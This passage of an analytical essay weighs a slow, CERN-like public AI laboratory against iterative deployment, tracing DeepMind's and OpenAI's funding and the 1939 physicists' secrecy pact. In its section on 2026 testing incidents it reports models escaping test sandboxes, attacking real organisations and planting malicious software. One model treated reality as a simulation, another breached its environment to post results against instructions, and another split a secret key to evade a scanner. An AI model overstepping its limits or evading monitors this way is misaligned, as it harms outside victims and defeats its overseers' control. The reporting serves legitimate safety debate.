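Negotiating the treaty could take years, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. CFG rejected a treaty like CERN's for this reason and prefers a Joint Undertaking, a legal form for partnerships between the EU and industry. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Hiring was slower, however, and EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of a recruitment drive in 2023. CFG also expects that a coalition of countries facing elections and economic trouble will be hard to lead. If EFAI starts on time, it will start nearly three years after von der Leyen's proposal, even though the governments involved mostly agree with one another. A treaty that has to include the US and China could not save time by using an EU legal form.

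Governments could avoid the wait by starting with a small group of friendly countries and admitting others later. But until the other big powers join, the laboratory is one more competitor, and in the racing models extra teams usually add to the danger. CFG hopes that a careful European laboratory would set an example and start a "race to the top". Ho and colleagues suggest that a strong neutral group of countries might make falling behind less frightening, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms would lower enmity and let the leader be more careful. But a laboratory close to the front would also shorten the leader's lead, so the overall effect could go either way. EFAI is probably too small to have much of either effect. A laboratory with €35 billion might be large enough to make American companies hurry, particularly if it hired some of their best researchers.

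## The view that a longer stay in the laboratory would not have been safer

A shared laboratory would be worth the delay and the secrecy only if AI is safer inside a laboratory than outside. OpenAI has disputed that premise since early 2023. It prefers iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of gradually more capable models to the public and uses what goes wrong with each to make the next safer.

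### Learning from use

Three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a company that planned "in a vacuum" would probably prepare for the wrong problems. It said people also needed time to try AI, decide what they wanted from it and pass laws while mistakes would still do little harm. If developers worked in private for twenty years and then released a system far more capable than any the public had used, everybody would have to adapt at once, and the developers might have only "one shot to get it right".

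Hassabis would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, but he concedes that the public race has sped up progress, let people get used to AI gradually and helped developers find faults.

Some faults in medical software appear only in use. Epic, an American health-records company, sold hospitals a program to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. A trial in a few hospitals could have found this fault before Epic sold the program to hundreds.

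Learning from use works only if the lessons from one model apply to the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it made sense to be very cautious with weak systems, as it had been with GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, replied that this misrepresents the history, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a developer can be very cautious and still learn from use.

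People must also be able to survive the mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI partly agrees. Its 2023 plan acknowledged that the balance of benefits and dangers might shift, and its later statement suggests keeping some future models in secure settings or limiting them to trusted users.

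The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that OpenAI would know when to stop. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI partly answered this doubt in September 2026 by holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

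### The overhang argument

Altman also wrote in his 2023 plan that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon but develop gradually, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is the gap between the computing power that developers could use to train a model and the amount they have actually used.

Models generally improve when developers train them with more computing power. According to this argument, if developers stopped training larger models, chipmakers would keep improving their chips for other customers, so the largest model that somebody could build would grow every year. When the restraint ended, or one developer broke it, the next model could use all of those chip improvements at once.

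Suppose a developer spends the same amount on every model, and the computing power that money buys doubles every two years. Over a decade, it could train five models, each with twice the computing power of the last. If it instead waits ten years, its next model will be trained with 32 times the computing power of its last one, and nobody will have learned anything from the four models it skipped.

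One reply is that the rate at which chips improve depends partly on what AI companies do. Demand for AI funds much of the investment in AI chips, so without chatbots the chips would have improved more slowly. If their performance doubled every four years instead of every two, the jump after a decade would be about sixfold rather than 32-fold. ChatGPT may have helped to use up one overhang, but the boom that followed also paid for many more chips. The doubling times are only illustrative, and nobody knows how fast AI chips would have improved without the boom.

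The overhang argument is also much stronger against a halt in training than against what Hassabis wanted. His laboratory would have kept building better systems, so its scientists would have seen the intermediate models. The public would have faced a sudden jump in capability, and so would the scientists if an outsider had used cheap chips to overtake them.

A jump might still be worth accepting if researchers used the extra years to make AI safer. But OpenAI argued in 2023 that its "best safety work" had come from its most capable models, so researchers who waited for safety before building anything stronger would lack the systems they needed to study. This is a good argument against stopping completely, but not against going slowly, since a laboratory could study each model for three years before training the next. OpenAI also suggested in its plan that the most advanced projects might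 one day agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Such a limit would create some overhang, so OpenAI can't have thought that danger outweighed everything else.

### Who can see inside a laboratory

Customers, academics, journalists and rivals can all look for a model's faults once a company sells it, but while it stays in the laboratory they can learn only what employees choose to tell them. Developers already have such unreleased models. In 2026, an OpenAI model that was still internal to the company disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

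Hassabis thinks the public is only three to six months behind the labs. In the slow path he describes, that gap would probably have grown to years. People outside would have had little say in how scientists built AGI, because they would have known little about it. This is an odd result for a plan whose supporters want more democratic control over AI than companies allow.

Even a laboratory's own staff may not notice what its models do. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside computer systems during a test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 records for such incidents and missed this one.

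A laboratory can let outsiders examine its models without releasing them to everyone. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR and three other organisations would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI invited these assessors, but a treaty could give inspectors a right of entry. The secrecy of today's companies is therefore a better argument for inspection than for early release, although millions of users would still find more ordinary faults than a few inspectors.

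### The testing incidents of 2026

A model under test can affect other people's computers if it reaches the internet, whereas a collision in the LHC stays in the tunnel. On 21 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The incident involved an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own, and added the January incident in September. Other companies disclosed similar cases that summer.

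Anthropic's later assessment gives the fullest account of how this could happen. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The instructions ruled out internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open. The models then attacked real organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the main public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

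The open connection was part of the problem, but Anthropic also found that the models were misaligned, meaning they did not behave as their developer intended. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's audits had not warned of anything this serious. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

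These incidents undermine the idea that an unreleased model is contained. Laboratory testing was in one respect more dangerous than release, because Claude ran in these tests without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic says the safeguards on one of those products would have blocked the three main incidents. This kind of failure also occurred in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model again took unauthorised actions, as described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

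OpenAI similarly said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). A month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, so OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. California has since sued over at least 80 alleged escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

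Supporters of slow development can fairly answer that none of these companies ran the kind of laboratory they want. OpenAI introduced its strictest isolation rules only after the Hugging Face incident, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A laboratory without competitors could have introduced such monitoring earlier despite that cost.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 also gives them some support. The company trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it when to stop. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it because it expected customers to agree. After further experiments, it now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. It could have run those experiments before releasing anything, and a laboratory with no customers would have had less reason to choose the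 more usable version.

Even a patient laboratory would have to trade isolation against realism in its tests. The more tightly it isolated a model, the less the tests would resemble real use, and the more easily the model might detect that it was being tested. Connecting the tests to real systems would make them more realistic but would carry some of the risks of release.

### Institutions and the pace of change

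Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that people on both sides pay too much attention to the models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change more slowly and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The same trials would have delayed treatments from the AlphaFold-like systems that Hassabis wanted to build first.

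If Kapoor and colleagues are right, when a model leaves the laboratory matters less than how hospitals, courts and employers prepare for it. They accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time", but institutions have to use that time to prepare. Institutions have little reason to reform for a system they have never seen, so another ten years of private research might have led to much less than ten years' worth of preparation. Kapoor and colleagues give priority to resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

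Their essay announces a research programme, so it mostly describes how they will look for evidence. Slow institutional change also doesn't protect a company from a model that breaks into its computers, because the attack works whether or not the company has adopted AI. OpenAI no longer seems to think that steady releases are enough for society to adapt. It wants the world to be able to take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that resilience and safety can keep up.

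### Failures before and after release

Whether more time in the laboratory makes AI safer depends largely on what share of serious failures developers can find before release.

| Failure | Who was using the system | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's program missed most sepsis cases | Hospitals | Checks on real patients after the sale |
| Bing's chatbot had disturbing conversations | Early public users | The users' own chats |
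| An OpenAI model evaded its restrictions | OpenAI employees | Monitored internal use |
| Claude broke into outside systems | Testers only | Searches of old test records |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was too prone to unauthorised actions | OpenAI, before release | The company's own safety work |

OpenAI describes the failure during employees' use in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model, which had disproved Erdős's conjecture, could work on a task for very long periods. OpenAI once told it to post the results of a programming contest only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted the results on the website. Other contestants copied its method. In another case, it split a secret access key into pieces so that a security scanner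 would not recognise it.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and let employees use the model again. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But the public had not used the model, so the episode is at least as good an argument for a long period of internal use before release.

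Five cases can't settle the question, and the published record is biased in both directions. Companies have little reason to publish faults they fix before release, while public failures make the news. But a company that held back a model may describe it publicly to look careful.

A dated list of serious failures would be better evidence, if it recorded when a model first behaved badly, when anybody noticed and who was using it. For each failure found after release, researchers could then ask whether a few hundred employees or trusted outsiders would have found it with another year of use. A longer stay in the laboratory would improve safety if they usually would have, but it would mainly postpone the failures if most depend on millions of users or on criminals looking for ways to misuse a model.

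OpenAI could begin such a list now. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If OpenAI published what each review missed, outsiders could count how many failures the earlier stages had caught.

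## Whether a research laboratory could pay for itself and keep control

A laboratory that tests a model for another year before releasing it also goes another year without sales, so somebody else has to pay for the staff and the chips. DeepMind and OpenAI both began as research laboratories with nothing to sell, and their founders wanted to keep an ordinary company from controlling AGI. DeepMind got its money from Google, and OpenAI got its from donors and later Microsoft, but neither ended up with the independence its founders had planned.

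### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind started in London in 2010 with a ten-year plan to build a program about as intelligent as a rodent. Investors kept asking Hassabis what his product was. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel invested a little over $2 million in 2011, and Elon Musk invested about $8 million in 2013. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says Thiel no longer wanted to invest by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked raising money even more.

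Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says he knew he was selling too cheaply but wanted Google's computing power, which would "accelerate our progress towards artificial general intelligence". He adds that DeepMind had set out to be the first company to build AGI. That ambition makes the early DeepMind a doubtful model of slow science, even though it was patient about products.

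DeepMind's founders did get one promise about control. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to oversee the use of the technology. Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or whether it had met, according to a Guardian article reproduced by the Oxford Martin School. Futurism, summarising a report in *1843* magazine, says that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board.

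If that is right, the board may have given Hassabis protection against DeepMind's new owner. But a secret board couldn't reassure anyone outside the company. In 2016 Musk, who was by then funding OpenAI as a competitor, wrote to its leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

### Asking for independence while losing money

When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate business within the group. Alphabet's executives refused. They considered AI too strategic to let go, and they pointed out that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told their staff that they planned to break away anyway. Negotiations over the separation failed in 2021.

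DeepMind's accounts show how weak its position was:

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million loss |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million profit |

DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019 add up to about £1.25 billion. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported that DeepMind also had more than £1 billion of debt due in 2019. Google waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that year. DeepMind was therefore seeking independence from the company that funded it and forgave its debts. The Verge Today concluded that if Google wanted its money's worth, it couldn't give DeepMind "anything like nonprofit status".

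The profits after 2020 do not show that DeepMind had become self-supporting. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* notes that turnover more than tripled in 2020 without a specific explanation, and mentions a suspicion of creative accounting. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that all its turnover came from other companies in the group, which paid it for research. Google sets the price and pays it, so Google largely decides how much profit DeepMind makes. The directors also relied on a written promise from Google to support the company for at least another twelve months.

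By 2024, little of DeepMind remained that could separate from Alphabet. Other Alphabet companies employed its whole workforce, so an independent DeepMind would first have had to hire its scientists from Alphabet. Hassabis was also not one of the two directors of the British company that still bore DeepMind's name.

DeepMind considered earning money outside Google by using AI to trade on financial markets. From late 2015 it discussed the idea with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and it later put more than twenty researchers and engineers on the project. In simulations the system sometimes beat the market. Hassabis never made the project a priority, and work on it gradually stopped.

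Trading can pay for an AI laboratory, as the hedge fund that financed the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown. But DeepMind's trading project would have had to make roughly £740 million a year to cover the company's 2019 costs, and nothing in the project's results suggests it was close.

### Google asks for products

ChatGPT's release meant that DeepMind could no longer leave products to others. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, Pichai promised that the combined group would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", The Verge Today reported. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. He was proud of "getting the shipping culture going" and called his laboratory the engine room of Google. He also told Albergotti that developers now have to divide their chips between training new models and running existing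 ones for customers. A laboratory without customers would not face that choice, but it would need another source of money for chips.

The products succeeded for a time. Google's Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, an account of DeepMind, Nolan (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Engineers blamed managers for neglecting programming skills while protecting search traffic and trying to beat ChatGPT. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who had returned from Character to help lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold with Hassabis, left for Anthropic.

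Employees were also losing a dispute over military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and staff in London tried to form a union. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), several people publicly said they had resigned over the deal. In Nolan's account of the dispute, the ethics board that Google had promised in 2014 plays no part.

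On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge without the title of chief executive and reports directly to Pichai. Some engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the laboratory and moving power from London to California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and freedom in research.

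Pichai and Hassabis explained the change differently in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Pichai praised that work but told the laboratory, "We have to continue to move fast and with clear purpose here." Hassabis may well have chosen the role, since it suits what he has said about AGI for years. Either way, the best-known advocate of a CERN for AI no longer manages the laboratory he founded, and his successor's job is to catch up.

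### OpenAI tries to do without a parent company

OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid DeepMind's position from the start. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a non-profit that would own the technology on behalf of the world but pay its researchers as a start-up would. In November he added that the board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

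These rules were stronger than any DeepMind had announced, but the laboratory had a reason to hurry because it existed to keep Google from being first.

Donations fell far short of what OpenAI needed to fund its research. It announced $1 billion in pledges when it opened in December 2015. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own figures, reported that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors.

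*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes emails that show when the founders realised how much money they would need. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that universities had until recently been able to keep up with companies because nobody knew how to combine many chips in one fast experiment, but that Google and Facebook had now learned how. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, and he wanted 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could still afford that, but spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, although he thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware".

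Sutskever made the CERN comparison himself. If a particle accelerator is too small, he wrote, physicists cannot work out how the universe works, and if computers are too slow, no amount of cleverness will produce AGI. He concluded that OpenAI should have the best results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. OpenAI had no shareholders to please at the time, so investors can't be the only reason AI laboratories race.

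OpenAI's founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a company, but not on who should control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he emailed them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they support its claim that he wanted a company too. The cost estimates are more reliable because Sutskever wrote them years before the lawsuit.

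In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI and to help it instead. The charter's example of when this might apply was a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a chance is a matter of opinion, and OpenAI left the details to be worked out case by case. It could also avoid the commitment by deciding that a rival was not careful enough.

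### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the non-profit's control. It capped the first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. If the same cap applied, that investment could have earned $100 billion before reaching it.

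Microsoft made a much larger investment in January 2023. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents about the deal, wrote that OpenAI was in effect handing Microsoft control until it had repaid more than Microsoft had invested. The non-profit's board was still legally in charge, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had kept the power that DeepMind's founders spent years asking for, but could not use it against the employees and Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

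OpenAI later planned to free the business from the non-profit's control, then dropped the plan. In Fortune (2025), Altman said that the non-profit would stay in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares. It gave the non-profit a stake worth $130 billion and Microsoft a 27 per cent stake, according to Fortune.

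OpenAI's non-profit holds a stake worth, on paper, almost a thousand times what it had raised in donations. It could sell some shares to pay for slow research on a scale that no university could match. But the shares are valuable because investors expect OpenAI to keep growing. If the board ordered the company to spend ten years in the laboratory, the shares needed to pay for that research would lose most of their value.

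### What a public laboratory could have afforded

CERN's members pay it about 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year. The table compares this with the computing cost of training leading models. The figures for 2018 and 2020 are estimates from Stanford University's AI Index, and Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Companies don't publish the cost of their 2026 models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models had been multiplying by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, $100 million would grow to about $1.4 billion in three years.

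| Item | Cost | Compared with a year of CERN contributions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a Google language model (2018) | About $3,000 | Almost nothing |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About $4 million | 0.3 per cent |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Over $100 million | 7 per cent |
| A leading model in 2026 | Perhaps $1.4 billion | Most of a year |
| Alphabet's forecast capital spending for 2026 | $175–185 billion | About 120 years |

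These training costs each cover a single run and leave out salaries, failed experiments and most of the price of the machines. Alphabet's figure covers all its data centres, including those for search and cloud customers. In 2018 DeepMind spent more on staff than on computing. Its turnover and loss that year imply total costs of about £570 million, of which £398 million went on staff.

A laboratory with CERN's income could probably have matched the leading AI developers until about 2022. If a chip cluster costs ten times as much as the training run, the cluster for GPT-4 cost about $1 billion. That is eight months of CERN's contributions, and CERN has spread larger costs over many years. By the same rule, the cluster for a 2026 model would cost $14 billion, or more than nine years of contributions, and its chips would last about four years. To be ready by 2022, the laboratory would have needed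 approval by 2018 or 2019 to have time to hire people and build.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory had rivals. Training costs rose so quickly partly because companies were trying to outspend each other. A laboratory with a monopoly could have managed with a new machine every five years, so it might have stayed affordable for much longer. A laboratory that had to keep up with Google would have run out of money soon after it opened.

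### Why governments did not pay

Governments could easily have found the money. Britain could have bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014 and covered all its costs from 2017 to 2019 for about £1.7 billion more. Even Sutskever's figure of $10 billion for AGI is less than CERN expects to spend on the Future Circular Collider.

But before 2022 a government had little reason to think this would be money well spent. Sutskever's estimate was in a private email, and an official who had seen it would have had good reason to doubt it. In the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He also expected OpenAI to solve adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool an AI system, by the end of the following month. Researchers are still working on both. He was much closer on chatbots, which he expected to be convincing by 2020, but nobody could have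 known in advance which of his predictions would be accurate.

CERN's founders could point to a working machine in California and the discoveries it was producing. The scientists who asked for public AI laboratories in 2017 and 2018 had impressive game-playing programs to show, but no agreed design for a machine that would lead to AGI. Companies were also already paying for AI research. A finance minister who looked at DeepMind's accounts would have seen a foreign company losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year on research in London, and might reasonably have preferred to let Google fund it.

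In 2017, Altman asked American officials for billions of dollars and warned them about a Chinese AGI project. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, a Free Press Journal summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that he promised evidence of the project but never supplied it. A more honest request might have done better. But Altman was asking for national funding to beat a rival, and a government that agreed would have expected speed and secrecy in return.

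OpenAI's leaders had thought about public money in similar terms. After Musk sent round an article about China's AI plans in July 2017, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman replied with three stages for OpenAI, which would be a non-profit until the end of the year, a company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". He didn't mention other countries. If Washington had agreed, the result would probably have looked more like the wartime atomic bomb project than CERN.

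Altman now wants governments to build their own computing centres and keep the benefits, as he wrote in a post reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects to hit $20 billion in annual revenue* (2025). That could help public research, but it would not change OpenAI's business or pace.

### The cheaper scientific path

Someone who prefers AlphaFold to chatbots can reply that most of these sums are irrelevant. DeepMind spent a few weeks training the version of AlphaFold that solved the protein-structure problem in 2020, using 128 cores of Google's own chips. That would have cost well under $100,000 at the prices Google charged outside customers. The protein structures it learned from were public because governments and charities had paid biologists to determine them. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its method, a university group in Seattle published a program that came close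 to AlphaFold's accuracy.

The reply is right that a public laboratory could have afforded the machines for dozens of projects like AlphaFold in 2020, and it still could. The expensive part was keeping a large team of highly paid people on a problem for years without knowing whether they would solve it. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaFold was an example of what Google's resources and time had made possible. AlphaFold has never been a significant source of revenue for Alphabet. Public science is quite good at funding long, uncertain research, though it would have had to offer much lower salaries than Google did.

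Cheap scientific systems also wouldn't have stopped other people from building general ones, and the same researchers can build both. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026. Nolan heard several explanations for that year's departures, including frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in a company about to go public. A public laboratory could have paid for AlphaFold's chips many times over, but it couldn't have offered researchers shares like those.

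## Nuclear physics from 1939 to 1946

In 1939 nuclear physicists had no products or shares to sell. Only a few groups could do the important experiments, and their members mostly knew one another. If scientists can hold back a dangerous technology by private agreement, these physicists had a better chance of doing so than the AI companies had in 2022.

### Szilard asks his colleagues to stop publishing

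Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If a neutron hit an atom's nucleus and made it release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the energy released would grow very quickly. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from patents. None of the mechanisms he had in mind would in fact have worked.

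In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. He wanted to find out whether this fission released neutrons and, if it did, to keep that from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, who later won UNESCO's support for CERN, to speak to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but Fermi did so by playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard wanted to take every precaution until he knew the danger wasn't real.

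Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on fission. He said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments but did not mention secrecy. The French therefore knew they had a competitor, but only Szilard had told them that anyone was considering secrecy.

By the middle of March both Szilard and Fermi had seen neutrons come out of uranium. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and then asked it to delay publication. Fermi disliked this but accepted the majority's wish. Then Joliot-Curie's group published the same discovery in *Nature*, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would show whether a chain reaction could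 sustain itself. He also expected Joliot-Curie to agree to withhold results if the Americans stayed silent, since they could read his work while he couldn't read theirs.

Szilard and his friends sent the physicists in Paris a definite proposal on 31 March. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, the most respected atomic physicist in Europe, went along with the plan although he doubted it would work. The conspirators, as Weart calls them, now needed only the French to agree.

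Joliot-Curie refused. On 7 April he cabled, "My opinion is to publish now." He believed in open science, and his group thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to publish first to get money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. A mistaken American news report had persuaded them that the main result was already public. Weart thinks they might have taken the idea more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

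On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about Columbia's results and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi found out that the man knew, and this was taken as proof that the results had leaked. Partly for that reason, George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish as well.

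Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end the pact, although he had never agreed to it. His reasons fit both games that people use to describe the AI race. He didn't trust the others to wait, which is the problem in a trust game, and a letter from Fermi might have helped with that. But he also wanted the credit and the funding for himself. Even a short delay in publishing could have mattered, because scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway after war broke out in September 1939.

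### American physicists censor themselves

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper with his calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also pressured the government by proposing to publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. A government committee met in April, but the only response on secrecy came from an admiral, who suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

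By then they had more to hide, because Fermi had just measured how many neutrons graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs. The number was low enough to make graphite a promising moderator, the material that a natural-uranium reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had allowed publication a year before, took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way.

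In May Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that might also undergo fission. Weart calls Turner's paper the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to hold it back. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of the process without noticing its connection with bombs. Even scientists in Britain protested its publication.

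Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a better system that month. He had become chair of a small committee at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier. Within a few weeks the censorship covered all American research on fission.

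Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he had an easier task. He needed a few editors in one country to agree, and he wrote to them while German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. He also protected his colleagues' careers, although Szilard had offered similar protection in 1939.

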